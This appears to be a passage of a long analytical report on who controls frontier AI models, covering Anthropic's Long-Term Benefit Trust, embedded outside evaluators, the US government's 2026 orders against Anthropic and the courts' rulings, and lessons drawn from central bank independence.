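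Sources disagree about how much the trustees can do with a notice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. According to loops, the charter gives the trust no such direct veto, only notice and the chance to act through its directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus also rules out any authority for the trustees over daily management or strategy. The narrower reading, that the trustees can advise and can hire and fire four directors, is more convincing.

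### Changing or ending the trust

Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for years, and the Wall Street Journal was still complaining about this on October 22, 2026. Four days later, the company made the agreement public by filing it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission as an exhibit to its prospectus, alongside a separate agreement among the founders.

Before the offering, Anthropic's charter offered no way around the trust, because converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other shareholders. But the trust agreement allowed a supermajority of investors to terminate the trust, a provision that Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch". The magazine's June 2026 article described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's despite this provision.

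Earlier reports put that supermajority at 85 percent, but the figure dates from before the founders had their special share or the public had any shares, and it may no longer apply. If it does, its effect depends on which shares count. If it means 85 percent of the general vote, the founders' 50.1 percent gives them a veto over ending the trust, and to end it they would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes. If it means 85 percent of all stock, including the nonvoting kind, the founders could not block the trust's termination by themselves, because they own roughly a tenth. Two suppliers, Amazon and Google, could block it together with their combined 28 percent, although Amazon alone would fall just short of the necessary 15 percent.

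*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the preliminary prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, without the investors' support. The two groups work in the same building and own stock in the same company, so they would probably be on the same side in a dispute with the trustees.

Anthropic defends the escape routes as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This has some merit, because a trust that nobody can alter would be dangerous if its trustees, who choose their own successors, became foolish or corrupt. The company also planned for the Class T share ending up with somebody who does not care about the mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, KSL reports, but the new holder would choose the directors who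 interpret them.

### A release that the trustees oppose

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a powerful new model. The founders and investors agree with them, but all the trustees think it is too dangerous. The formal steps would go roughly as follows. The times are estimates.

1. The trustees have to find out. They may hear from management or from a director, but a release may not trigger their right to formal notice.
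2. They advise the company against it. This takes a day or two. The managers can listen politely and release the model anyway.
3. They ask the directors they elected to stop the release, and the board can meet within days. If the other three directors favor the release, all four of the trust's directors must vote against it. These directors owe their duties to the company and can lawfully disagree with the trustees who chose them.
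4. If one of the four refuses, the trust can remove that director. Delaware law generally lets the only holder of a class of stock act by signing a paper, so the removal itself might take a day. Finding a replacement takes longer, and an employee vote could add weeks.
5. The founders and employees can fight back by trying to overrule the trust, or the employees can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

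The founders' 50.1 percent does not help them at the fourth step, because the general vote cannot remove the trust's directors. Public shareholders cannot block anything either. If the trustees had four loyal directors, they would probably win within a week. Otherwise the dispute could last for months, with the model on sale throughout. The company could later withdraw the model if it had kept the weights, but it could not undo what customers had done with it.

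An empty seat would make things worse for the trustees, because the vote could then split three to three, and under the charter in force before the offering the chief executive broke ties. One of the trust's seats was empty for much of 2026. Its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, joined only in mid-April. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October, when loops urged it to hurry. The trust's choices made up a majority of the board for only a matter of weeks that spring, and the trustees then let the majority lapse for at least four months.

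A board majority has one advantage over OpenAI's safety committee, whose written power to halt a model concerns releases. Anthropic's board can stop the company from using a model internally as well as from releasing it. Control over internal use may be more important, since Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in the prospectus as "closing the loop", meaning AI that does the work of improving AI.

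### Are the trustees independent?

The main argument for the trust is that its members have little to gain financially from giving in. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls them "financially disinterested", and Anthropic (2026) repeated when it announced Bernanke's arrival that they hold no equity. As the company becomes more valuable, its founders and investors have more to gain from breaking the terms, but the trustees have hardly any more to gain, at least financially.

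Cuéllar's move weakens this argument. A trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy it now, whatever stock he owns. There is no evidence that any such hope influenced Cuéllar, but a suspicious rival could still believe it did. A rule that barred trustees from working for Anthropic for some years after leaving the trust would be a small burden on the company and would remove the doubt.

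Defenders can also point to the directors the trust has appointed, including Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, who worked in the Trump White House; and Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They have reputations of their own and would be hard to bully. The appointments show that the trust uses its formal power, but not that it would use that power against the founders, since nobody has reported that the founders objected to any of the appointments.

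Another criticism is that a group which picks its own members answers to nobody, but the obvious alternatives are worse for this purpose. If the founders or shareholders picked the trustees, they would be choosing their own supervisors, and if the US government did, foreign rivals would trust the body even less. A more serious problem is the present trustees' expertise. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants on the trust, yet the four trustees made their careers in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". OpenAI's Foundation, despite its weaknesses, did appoint a well-known AI safety researcher to its board. The trustees can take advice, and good sense may matter more than technical knowledge when they are deciding whether to defy a chief executive. But if the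 chief executive insists that a model is safe, they will need someone on their own side who can tell whether that is true.

Shareholders everywhere control companies by choosing directors, so the complaint that the trust's power is indirect is weaker than it sounds. Critics are right that the trust is untested, since it has never had a public conflict with Anthropic's management. In such a conflict, the trustees would depend on the staff as much as OpenAI's board did in 2023, with the added difficulty that Anthropic's employees have votes.

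### What outsiders can inspect

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives outsiders some of the evidence. The report, the first of a planned annual series, measures progress toward the company's purpose and closes with about two pages of commentary from the trust. Outsiders also get the disclosures that US law requires of any listed company, which contain a lot about finances but rather little about what an unreleased model can do.

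In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had embedded six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and given them access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

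OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Using four organizations reduces the risk that a problem goes unnoticed because one assessor is friendly or careless. Delays can still matter a lot when a model may be obsolete within months.

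These people can check things that trustees and shareholders cannot, including whether the company has models that outsiders know nothing about. That makes them more useful to a worried rival than anything in the share structure. But they have less power than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can fine a bank or close it. METR is there at the company's invitation and can only write a report. A redaction that looks narrow to Anthropic may also cover the very fact that a competitor or a foreign ministry wanted to know.

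METR and the trust would both be more effective if METR had a duty to warn the trustees directly. The trustees would no longer depend on management to tell them about a dangerous model, and METR's findings would reach people who can replace most of the board.

### Who has reason to feel reassured

Anthropic's staff have the best reason to trust the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They have a vote on some of its choices, and on Mowshowitz's reading they can join the founders to overrule it. The founders are also secure as long as at least three of them stay. Investors have some reassurance in knowing what they bought, although it came with a warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

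The trust also gives the public some assurance. Its four trustees, who own no stock in the company, chose most of the directors and can act without waiting for quarterly results to improve. Whether they would depends on their character, which outsiders can only guess at. A competitor has less assurance, because neither the trust's purpose nor its powers include treating competitors fairly. The competitor can read METR's reports, and for $2 million it can gain the right to sue, though it would probably lose.

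A foreign government has the least reason to rely on the trust. A Chinese official would see a former head of the US central bank, the head of a Washington security think tank and a physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense. They may all have great integrity, but the official would expect them to act on behalf of the United States. The trust also does nothing to shield Anthropic from the US government, which issued orders to the company in 2026.

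## The US government's orders to Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US government used its legal powers against Anthropic twice, first over limits the company had placed on the military's use of Claude, and then over foreigners' access to its newest models.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself.

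In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop the two on autonomous killing and surveillance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

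On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might force it to supply Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry for national defense. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

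At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth banned everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, the ban would stop a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a memo that described Anthropic as hostile. Yet two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

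### The supply chain designations in court

Hegseth issued the formal designations on March 3 under two laws. A 2010 law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology that an agency buys. The 2018 law also sends legal challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

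On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued an injunction blocking the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2010 law. The department could still stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case went on. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not yet answer them. They decided that the harm of having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war outweighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

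Lin gave her final judgment on August 27. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had misapplied the 2010 law, which Congress aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. By then the government had conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's boycott and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not argued that claim well enough.

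On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform. Lin had taken a different view of similar evidence. The refusals she described came from the commercial version of Claude, which a public health agency had been using, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to the operation.

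Lin's account of the facts is more persuasive, but the 2018 law gives the government more latitude. A company that trains each new version of a model can influence what that version will refuse to do. That influence fits the law's phrase "otherwise manipulate" better than it fits sabotage by an adversary, but every AI supplier has it. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what now counts as a risk.

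The designation under the 2018 law is still in force. Fortune reported that Hegseth refused in June to change it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, since it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department's contractors can use Claude in their work for other customers but not for the department. Relations with the rest of the government have recovered enough that on October 27 Anthropic announced an expanded partnership with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies.

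### The export letter of June 12

Anthropic received the second order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a license before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 (Bloomberg, via News Times, 2026). Lutnick also threatened criminal charges if the company disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

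Export controls usually work through published rules that tell every company which goods need a license for which countries. With an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department can instead privately tell one company that a particular export now needs a license, without publishing a rule. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also count sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export", so the letter to Anthropic applied to foreign employees in its American offices.

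Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An American company had told officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any bypass.

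The letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off every customer because the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). An email address or a credit card does not establish citizenship, and serving even one foreigner by mistake could have been a crime.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power to control remote access. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress also asked whether the department had skipped a legally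 required public notice process. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

The government and Anthropic settled the matter through negotiation before any court ruled on it. On June 26, Lutnick let organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after the company also agreed to look for and address security risks, DW reported. Access returned worldwide on July 1. Lutnick said the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

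The commitment on releases matters most for custody. An export license governs who may receive a product, but the government used the license requirement to gain a say in how Anthropic releases its models. OpenAI was also affected. It released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of partners the government had approved. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes these arrangements as an ad hoc regulatory regime.

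### What each power can compel

A state can make a custodian supply a model, stop supplying it, disclose information or change its terms. The American powers differ in which of these they reach:

| Power | What it can compel | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing suppliers | Nothing directly, though the government can make new terms the price of a contract | The demand for "all lawful uses" |
| Supply chain designation | Refusal of supply, by shutting the company out of certain government contracts | One struck down, one in force |
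| Defense Production Act | Supply and disclosure, with its power to change terms in doubt | Threatened only |
| "Is informed" letter | Refusal of supply to foreigners without a license, which gives officials leverage over terms and disclosure | In effect June 12 to 30 |

Only the Defense Production Act could have forced Anthropic to serve the military. It lets the president make a company accept a defense order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. It is debatable whether this extends to a product the company does not sell, such as Claude without its limits. The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in 2023 to order AI developers to report large training runs and safety test results.

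None of these powers clearly allows the government to seize model weights. President Truman took over the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Seizing weights would also need authority from Congress or the Constitution, and the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay fair compensation. The Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. A 1948 conscription law still allows the president to take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but Congress wrote it for factories and mines, so applying it to model weights would likely prompt a lawsuit.

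The government may not need to seize a model, because forcing Anthropic to supply one can achieve much the same result. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic provides a model to the military or its contractor, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic also cannot see what the military asks the model to do. An order to supply an unrestricted version would therefore put a working copy beyond the company's control, while the company kept its own copy and could not claim that anyone had taken the model.

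In the original dispute, the military already had Claude on its systems, and the limits on surveillance and weapons were only promises in a contract, so Anthropic was relying on the Department of War to keep them. A custodian that wants its limits to hold should run the model on its own machines, although a military is unlikely to accept that for classified work.

### Who should set the limits

The government argues that decisions about war belong to officials whom voters can remove. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to Michael, the company's leaders had offered to allow exceptions to their limits if the department called in real time to ask. That is a poor arrangement for a commander in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank that supported the government in court.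 He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology.

Anthropic argued that the law has fallen behind the technology, so "lawful" permits things that legislators never considered. It also argued that it knew better than its customers what its models could do reliably. It did not claim a right to the military's business, and the government did not need to punish it to buy from someone else. The government is right that it can refuse to buy on Anthropic's terms, but it went too far when it tried to drive away the company's other customers.

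In the export dispute the roles were reversed, and the government imposed a limit while Anthropic objected to how it did so. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials could reply that if a flaw gives foreign spies a powerful hacking tool, the spies could use it throughout a month of consultation. A statute could therefore allow short emergency orders, followed by a prompt hearing. The 2018 supply chain law already lets an agency delay notice to a supplier in urgent cases.

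Members of Congress have made three major proposals to let the government block dangerous AI models, but none had become law by early December 2026. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.

### What a rival state would conclude

A Chinese official studying these disputes would notice that the limits Anthropic defended did little for China. They protected Americans from mass surveillance, but the same terms allowed cyberattacks and intelligence work against foreigners. The limit on autonomous weapons would help anyone those weapons might target, but only while it remained in force.

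The official might still give Anthropic some credit for holding out. The company risked an agreement worth up to $200 million and feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Accepting those risks is better evidence of intent than a statement of values, but the good publicity that followed the refusal weakens that evidence. Amodei told his staff that the public saw them as heroes. The refusal also could not stop the Pentagon from using AI, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the ban.

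The courts slowed the government down. Lin blocked most of its measures within a month, and few companies elsewhere could sue their own defense ministry and win even part of the case. But she was enforcing an American company's rights to free speech and a fair hearing. A foreign government would benefit only if its interests matched the company's and the company chose to sue. Anthropic complied with the June restrictions within hours, and they ended after 18 days without a ruling on whether they were legal.

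The June letter would worry a rival most, because a similar order could stop a custodian from honoring its agreement. Suppose that China agreed to leave a powerful model in California on condition that Chinese inspectors could examine it. Under the theory of deemed exports, the Commerce Department could immediately bar the inspectors by sending the custodian a private letter. If the custodian let them in anyway, it could face criminal charges. The agreement would therefore have to bind the US government as well as the company.

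## The independence of the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank

A central bank issues a country's money and steers its interest rates. A government that controls the central bank can print money to pay its bills or make borrowing cheap before an election, and many governments have done both. Most rich democracies have now given up the right to order their central banks around. The best-known examples are the Federal Reserve, or Fed, in the United States and the European Central Bank, or ECB, which manages the euro for 21 countries. The June letter to Anthropic showed how quickly a host state can override a company that holds a powerful asset. Central banks offer the best evidence on whether a state can bind itself not to override the institution that holds such an asset.

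### Why a government would tie its own hands

*Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on the Fed, begins with the history of the Revolutionary War. The Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless, and George Washington warned of mutiny. Congress then turned to a new bank whose directors, according to the ruling, answered only to private stockholders.

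Two centuries later, economists explained why a promise to print less would not have been enough. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) described time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce may no longer be the best one to follow once people have relied on it. In one of their examples, a government says it will never build dams to protect houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, the government will want to protect them, so they have good reason to ignore the announcement.

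*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) analyzes the problem for inflation. Employers and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labor turns out cheaper than planned, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls for a while. The government is therefore tempted to create more inflation than people expect.

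A made-up example shows what follows. Let x be actual inflation in percent and e the inflation that people expected. Suppose the cost to the country is

x² − 8(x − e)

The first term is the harm from inflation, and the second is the benefit of a surprise. The cost is lowest when x is 4, whatever people expect.

| People expect | Government delivers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −16 |
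| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 32 |

If people believe a government's promise of zero inflation, the government does best by breaking it. But workers and employers can work this out, so they expect 4 percent from the start. The country ends up with 4 percent inflation and no extra jobs, a loss of 16 instead of zero. This happens even though the government in this example wants only to help its citizens.

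In a companion paper the same year, Barro and Gordon showed that reputation can help, because a government that faces the same public every year may keep its word now so that people will believe it later. This works only if the government cares enough about the future, which is less likely when an election is a month away.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who counts the harm from inflation double would choose 2 percent. People would expect 2 percent, and the harm to the public would fall from 16 to 4. A banker who counts it four times over would choose 1 percent, and the harm would fall to 1. Rogoff warned against choosing a banker who cared only about inflation, because that banker would do nothing to soften a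 recession after, say, a jump in oil prices. Similarly, rivals might want the custodian of an AI system to be more cautious than any of them, but a custodian that refused every use would also refuse to help during an epidemic.

### What stops the government from taking the power back

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, objected that delegation only moves the problem. The government no longer sets interest rates, but it can still overrule or replace the banker or change the law, and it has the same reasons as before to interfere.

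The example makes this objection look more serious, because the government gains more from a betrayal when people trust the banker more. Suppose the banker delivers 2 percent inflation, as people expect, and the government then takes control and delivers 4. The government's loss falls from 4 to 0, a gain of 4. If the banker had brought inflation down to 1 percent, the government would gain 9 by doing the same.

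A government can take back a central bank's power, but only slowly and publicly. A legislature needs months to amend a central banking law, and by then everyone expects higher inflation, so the government loses the surprise it was after. Slowness and publicity would not protect a powerful AI model in the same way. A government that openly seized one might face protests, lawsuits or sanctions, but it would still have the model.

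Posen (1995) argued instead, in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, that independence lasts where a powerful group wants it to, usually banks and other lenders, who lose money when inflation rises. He built an index of how effectively the financial industry in each country could oppose inflation. The index predicted independent central banks and low inflation, and once he took it into account, legal independence added little to the prediction of inflation.

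The Second Bank of the United States had defenders who were too weak to save it. Congress chartered the bank in 1816 and let the president appoint only five of its 25 directors. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend its charter in 1832 and easily won reelection, and the bank lost its national role. Jackson did not have to break any rule about the bank's independence, because he could let its charter expire. The country then went through financial panics in 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907 before it created the Fed in 1913.

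An AI custodian would need defenders too. Businesses that depended on the model would object if a government cut off their access, but they might not if it took over the custodian and kept the service running. Foreign governments would object loudly to a takeover, and politicians in the host state might see that as a reason to support it.

### The working parts

Central bank independence has several parts, and they block different kinds of pressure.

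| Part | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Long terms | Seven governors serve 14 years each, and one term ends every two years | Six executive board members serve eight years each and cannot serve again |
| Protection from dismissal | The president needs "cause" | Only the EU's Court of Justice can retire a board member, at the bank's request |
| Own income | It lives on its earnings, mostly interest, and sets its own budget | It lives on its earnings, with capital from national central banks |
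| Narrow, measurable goal | Stable prices, which it defines as 2 percent inflation, along with high employment | Stable prices come first, and the bank also aims for 2 percent |
| Limits on lending to government | It buys government bonds from investors, not from the Treasury | The treaty bans lending to governments and buying bonds directly from them |
| Published decisions | It names who voted for what and releases minutes after three weeks | It gives its reasons and summarizes the debate, without naming voters |

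Removing one protection can weaken the others. If Congress controlled the governors' budget, a president who cannot fire them could still get it cut. A central bank whose officials had secure jobs and plenty of money could still finance a war if nothing limited its lending to the government.

The staggered terms are meant to stop any president from quickly replacing the whole board. One term ends every two years, so a president normally fills two of the seven seats in four years and needs almost two terms to fill a majority. But governors often leave early. Lisa Cook, the governor at the center of the 2026 case, first joined the board to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term, for example. A majority matters a lot because the board can also remove the heads of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, who hold five of the 12 votes on interest rates.

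Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so they have much less of this protection. But they have an advantage over the Fed's governors in that no politician appoints them.

### Does independence work?

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, scored the central banks of 16 rich countries on a scale where 4 was the most independent. They compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and had inflation of about 3 percent. New Zealand scored 1 and had 7.6 percent, and Spain scored 1.5 and had 8.5 percent. Low inflation seemed to come without slower growth or higher unemployment, since neither had a visible connection with independence.

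The correlation covers only sixteen countries, and it does not show that independence caused low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation may demand both an independent bank and low inflation. Belgium scored only 2 for independence but had about the same inflation as the United States, which scored 3.5. Belgium had tied its currency to those of low-inflation neighbors, which was another way to keep a promise of low inflation.

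*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, but the rate at which governments replaced their central bank governors did. Argentina, for example, changed governors nearly once a year. Turnover is also an imperfect measure, because high inflation can lead to a governor's removal. Still, a rival may learn more about an AI custodian's independence from how often its leaders leave before their terms end than from its charter.

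Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, compared countries before and after they reformed their central banks. Reform reduced inflation most in countries where courts and legislatures placed moderate limits on politicians. It did less where those limits were weak, because politicians ignored the new law, and where they were strong, because policy was already fairly good. In some countries government spending rose after the reform, perhaps because politicians who had lost one way of pleasing voters turned to another. Garriga and Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective than We Thought*, were more optimistic, finding that legal independence went along with lower inflation across 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013.

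These studies compare countries, but Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, studied only the United States. He used presidential archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. A meeting is not always pressure, since presidents also call the Fed during a banking crisis. To help separate pressure from ordinary contact in his statistical model, Drechsel used a known case. Before the 1972 election, Nixon pressed Fed chair Arthur Burns to cut interest rates, without firing anyone. Drechsel estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by roughly 8 percent and brings no lasting gain in output. The direction of this effect is believable, but its exact size is doubtful because the estimate depends heavily on one president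 in a decade that also had two oil shocks.

Turkey shows what happens when a president does fire central bankers. A 2001 law had made its central bank independent, with stable prices as the main goal. In 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, gained the power to appoint the bank's governor alone. He dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, after less than five months in office, two days after Ağbal raised the main interest rate to 19 percent. Ağbal's successor cut it to 14 percent by the end of the year. The lira lost about 44 percent of its value against the dollar in 2021, and official inflation reached 85.5 percent in October 2022. After the 2023 election, Erdoğan let a new team raise rates to 50 percent.

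Turkey's central bank remained formally independent under the 2001 law throughout. The president had changed only who could hire and fire its leaders. The lira fell by as much as 15 percent when trading opened after Ağbal's dismissal. There is no comparable market whose prices would reveal a loss of confidence in an AI custodian.

### The two rulings of June 29, 2026

On August 20, 2025, a housing official accused Cook of mortgage fraud, saying that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence. President Trump posted within half an hour that she "must resign, now!!!" and declared her fired five days later. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before. Cook denied the accusation and sued, and a district court kept her in office.

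The Supreme Court let that order stand, five to four. The government had argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, that any concern about a governor's integrity was reason enough, and that a court could not keep a governor in office during a lawsuit. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected all three arguments because any one of them would have let the president fire governors at will in practice. He held that before being fired, a governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so.

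Roberts did not fully define "cause", but he set a "substantial" threshold. Whether misconduct meets it depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Courts should ask whether it shows that the governor is unfit or whether the president just wants somebody "more congenial". The threshold also protects governors who have done nothing wrong, since a governor who knew she could lose her job over any past mistake might vote more cautiously.

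On the same day, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the other way, by six votes to three. Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, because they did not fit his priorities. The law allowed him to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The court struck down that protection and overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld it. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be free to fire them. The court considers the FTC's work executive because the agency writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies on behalf of the United States.

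The Fed also writes rules and punishes banks, so the court needed a reason to treat it differently, and it relied on history. In 1791 the First Congress chartered a national bank that private stockholders mostly controlled, and a later Congress chartered a similar one in 1816. Roberts concluded that the founding generation wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians and that the Fed continues this tradition.

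The argument is open to attack, because those early banks were much less powerful than the Fed and were largely private businesses. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests a simpler explanation, that a majority of the judges thought political control of interest rates would be harmful. That seems right, since Roberts himself wrote that he did not want to sow doubt about one of the world's most important financial institutions.

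Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The Fed's position is somewhat stronger than this suggests, because three of the four dissenters in Cook's case objected mainly to how much the court had decided at such an early stage. The government had not disputed that the Fed's protection was constitutional, and only Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck it down.

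### What this means for a new American custodian

Suppose Congress put the most powerful AI models under an independent federal commission whose members the president could not fire at will. After these rulings, their protection from removal would probably not survive if the commission also licensed AI companies, wrote rules for them or fined them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that, in the court's view, an agency uses executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties.

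Congress could cite the early national banks as a model for the Fed, but it had no similar precedent for an independent custodian of dangerous technology. The closest equivalent to a powerful AI system in the 1790s may have been the federal arsenals, which answered to the War Department.

A few ways around the problem remain, each with a drawback.

The court noted that Congress has chartered many bodies that hold no executive power, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. Congress could also charter a private corporation that stores model weights and runs the models under fixed terms but has no authority over anyone else. The president could not simply fire its directors, but the government could still send the corporation a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

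The Fed's governors already have protection from removal, but Roberts warned in a footnote that the ruling may not cover new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. Brookings points out that nobody knows how far this warning applies. Giving the Fed control of AI could therefore put its existing independence at risk. Its staff also have expertise in banking rather than AI.

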